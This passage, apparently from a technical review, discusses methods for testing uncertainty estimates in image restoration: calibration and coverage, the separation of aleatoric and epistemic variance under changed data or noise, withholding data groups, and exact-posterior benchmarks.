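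Faye, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Bregman geometry-aware split Gibbs sampling for Bayesian Poisson inverse problems*, did measure coverage. They compared samplers on denoising, deblurring and a simulated positron emission tomography (PET) scan, using images with the random noise that comes from counting photons. For each sampler, they calculated intervals at many levels and measured how far the share of true pixel values inside the intervals was from the stated level.

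The best-calibrated sampler was often among the least accurate. In denoising with strong noise, the sampler with the lowest calibration error, 0.039, also had the lowest PSNR, 23.9 decibels. One version of the paper's own sampler reached 27.4 decibels but had a calibration error of 0.113. In the PET test, the sampler with the lowest calibration error again had the lowest PSNR. The two-pixel network that ignores the camera shows how this can happen. Its intervals have perfect coverage at every level, although half of its variance is avoidable.

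Faye and colleagues chose the samplers' step sizes partly by calibration error, so that error is not a fully independent test of calibration. They also map, for each pixel, the lowest level at which the interval contains the true value. For a calibrated sampler, these levels would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Faye and colleagues interpret levels near 1 over most of an image as a high probability that the intervals contain the truth. But by their own definition, such levels mean that only very wide intervals contain it, which would be a sign of overconfidence.

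Even a correct coverage figure doesn't identify the source of a problem. If too few true values fall inside the intervals, the generative model may have learned the wrong kind of image, which is an epistemic error, or the model may be right but the sampler's approximation inaccurate.

### Changing the amount of data and the noise

An evaluator can test the two parts separately by changing one source of uncertainty and seeing how each estimate responds. Tanno and colleagues did this by retraining their brain-scan model on datasets of different sizes. In such an experiment on the two-pixel problem at a = 1, the estimates should match the correct variances in the table. In the last two rows, the developer adds random noise with variance 0.5 to the training targets, and the aleatoric variance is that of the noisy target.

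| Training pairs | Added noise | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, point out that it isn't enough to check that the epistemic estimate falls with more data and the aleatoric estimate rises with more noise. The total uncertainty does both, so a method that reported the total under both names would pass. They therefore also require each estimate to stay constant when only the other source changes.

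They tested this on image, wine and brain-signal classification with dropout, ensembles and two other methods. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, and in the other they randomly changed between 0% and 100% of the labels. No combination of methods met every requirement. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the aleatoric estimates usually rose as the training set grew, although the real ambiguity of the pictures had not changed. Splitting the entropy worked better than a version of Kendall and Gal's variance split adapted to classification. With the variance split, label noise clearly raised both estimates.

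A network trained on fewer examples also takes fewer training steps and may underfit. To compensate, de Jong and colleagues repeated the smaller training sets more often. But many repetitions of a few examples can make a network memorise them and become overconfident, which might explain why the aleatoric estimates were low at first. De Jong and colleagues also used the network's accuracy as a substitute for the true uncertainty, which they could not observe.

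Requiring that epistemic uncertainty not change with noise is too strict for regression. In the table, the correct epistemic variance doubles along with the aleatoric variance, so a method that reported exactly these values would fail. A better test for a model like this one also doubles the number of pairs, as in the last row, so that the epistemic variance should stay at 0.01. For a deep network, nobody knows exactly how many extra pairs would compensate for the noise.

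Adding known noise also tests the size of the aleatoric estimate, but only the part due to that noise. Hu and colleagues added noise to the sharp targets in a super-resolution experiment on photographs of the retina and compared the learned standard deviation with that of the added noise. When they added no noise, they treated zero as the correct standard deviation. However, the network received images shrunk threefold in each direction, so its uncertainty should have included the lost detail. A fairer test would check whether adding noise with a variance of 0.5 raises the learned variance by 0.5.

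### Withholding one kind of content

Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues, in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, train two versions of each model. The control version is trained on all the data, and the second on the same data with most or all of one group removed. Both versions then make predictions for that group. The inputs are identical, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is too. A good method should therefore estimate higher epistemic uncertainty for the second version than for the control, and the same aleatoric uncertainty for both.

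They tested this on 29 time series of weekly demand for industrial gas, covering seven years, and on synthetic data. They divided the real series into groups with low, medium and high variability and withheld 98% or 100% of one group. Ensembles and dropout passed in almost all configurations, while evidential regression failed in almost all of them. The usual tests would not have revealed this failure, because evidential regression's predictions and overall coverage were about as good as the others' when no data were missing.

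All the methods did poorly when the missing group had low variability. Removing 98% or 100% of a group made little difference, possibly because similar examples remained in the other groups. This is a general difficulty with withholding data. For example, a network trained on photographs without text may still have learned about sharp edges from buildings.

Pasini and colleagues' measure compares the epistemic estimate with the aleatoric one, so it can also rise when the aleatoric estimate falls. They therefore have to inspect the aleatoric estimate separately. Their test checks only the direction of the change. The increase in squared error on the withheld group, from the control model to the model trained without that group, would give a rough target for the size of the change.

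They also count bias as aleatoric, because neither more data nor another model from the same family would remove it. But bias can be the main effect of content missing from the training data, as it was for the two-pixel networks trained without pictures of lamps. A restoration test should treat such bias as a failure of the epistemic estimate, because adding the missing pictures and using a suitable model would remove the error.

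### Problems with a known answer

If the evaluator chooses a simple enough distribution of clean images, the posterior over images has an exact formula, and its spread is the true aleatoric uncertainty. The two-pixel problem is one example. Xu and colleagues used another, in which each "image" is a point in two dimensions drawn from a mixture of eight normal distributions. The measurement is linear with normally distributed noise, so the posterior is also a mixture of normal distributions.

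They compared an exact method with common samplers that steer each sample towards the measurement. The exact method gives more weight to starting noise that leads to a good fit with the measurement, and its samples were about as close to the posterior as two sets of true posterior samples are to each other. Steered samples were about 200 to 800 times further away by two measures and 6 to 14 times by a third. They also put the wrong share of samples in each cluster, however strong the steering was. On a real photograph, every image from such a sampler could look convincing even if the sampler gave the wrong probability for each version of a detail.

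The exact method doesn't work for images, because by 128 dimensions nearly all the weight falls on a single random draw. For photographs, Xu and colleagues use a separate, approximate sampler, and they state that the two-dimensional test does not show that it samples the right posterior. Every test of this kind has the same limitation, because the posterior for real photographs has no exact formula.

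The most direct test of epistemic uncertainty is to retrain the model on fresh datasets and measure how much its predictions vary, as Jiménez and colleagues did with 20 datasets and ten seeds for each. This gives a reference for both the size and the ranking of the epistemic variance. It doesn't capture bias, which the evaluator can measure only if the true mean is also known. That is possible if the clean images come from a distribution with an exact posterior.

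Training time is a serious obstacle in restoration. Hu and colleagues needed 62 hours to train one MRI network, so training 200 would take about 17 months on the same graphics processor. Fresh datasets are also scarce. Developers can simulate unlimited new noise for the same photographs, but that leaves out the variation from collecting different photographs. Dividing a large collection into separate parts includes that variation, but the result then describes networks trained on one part rather than the network trained on the whole collection.
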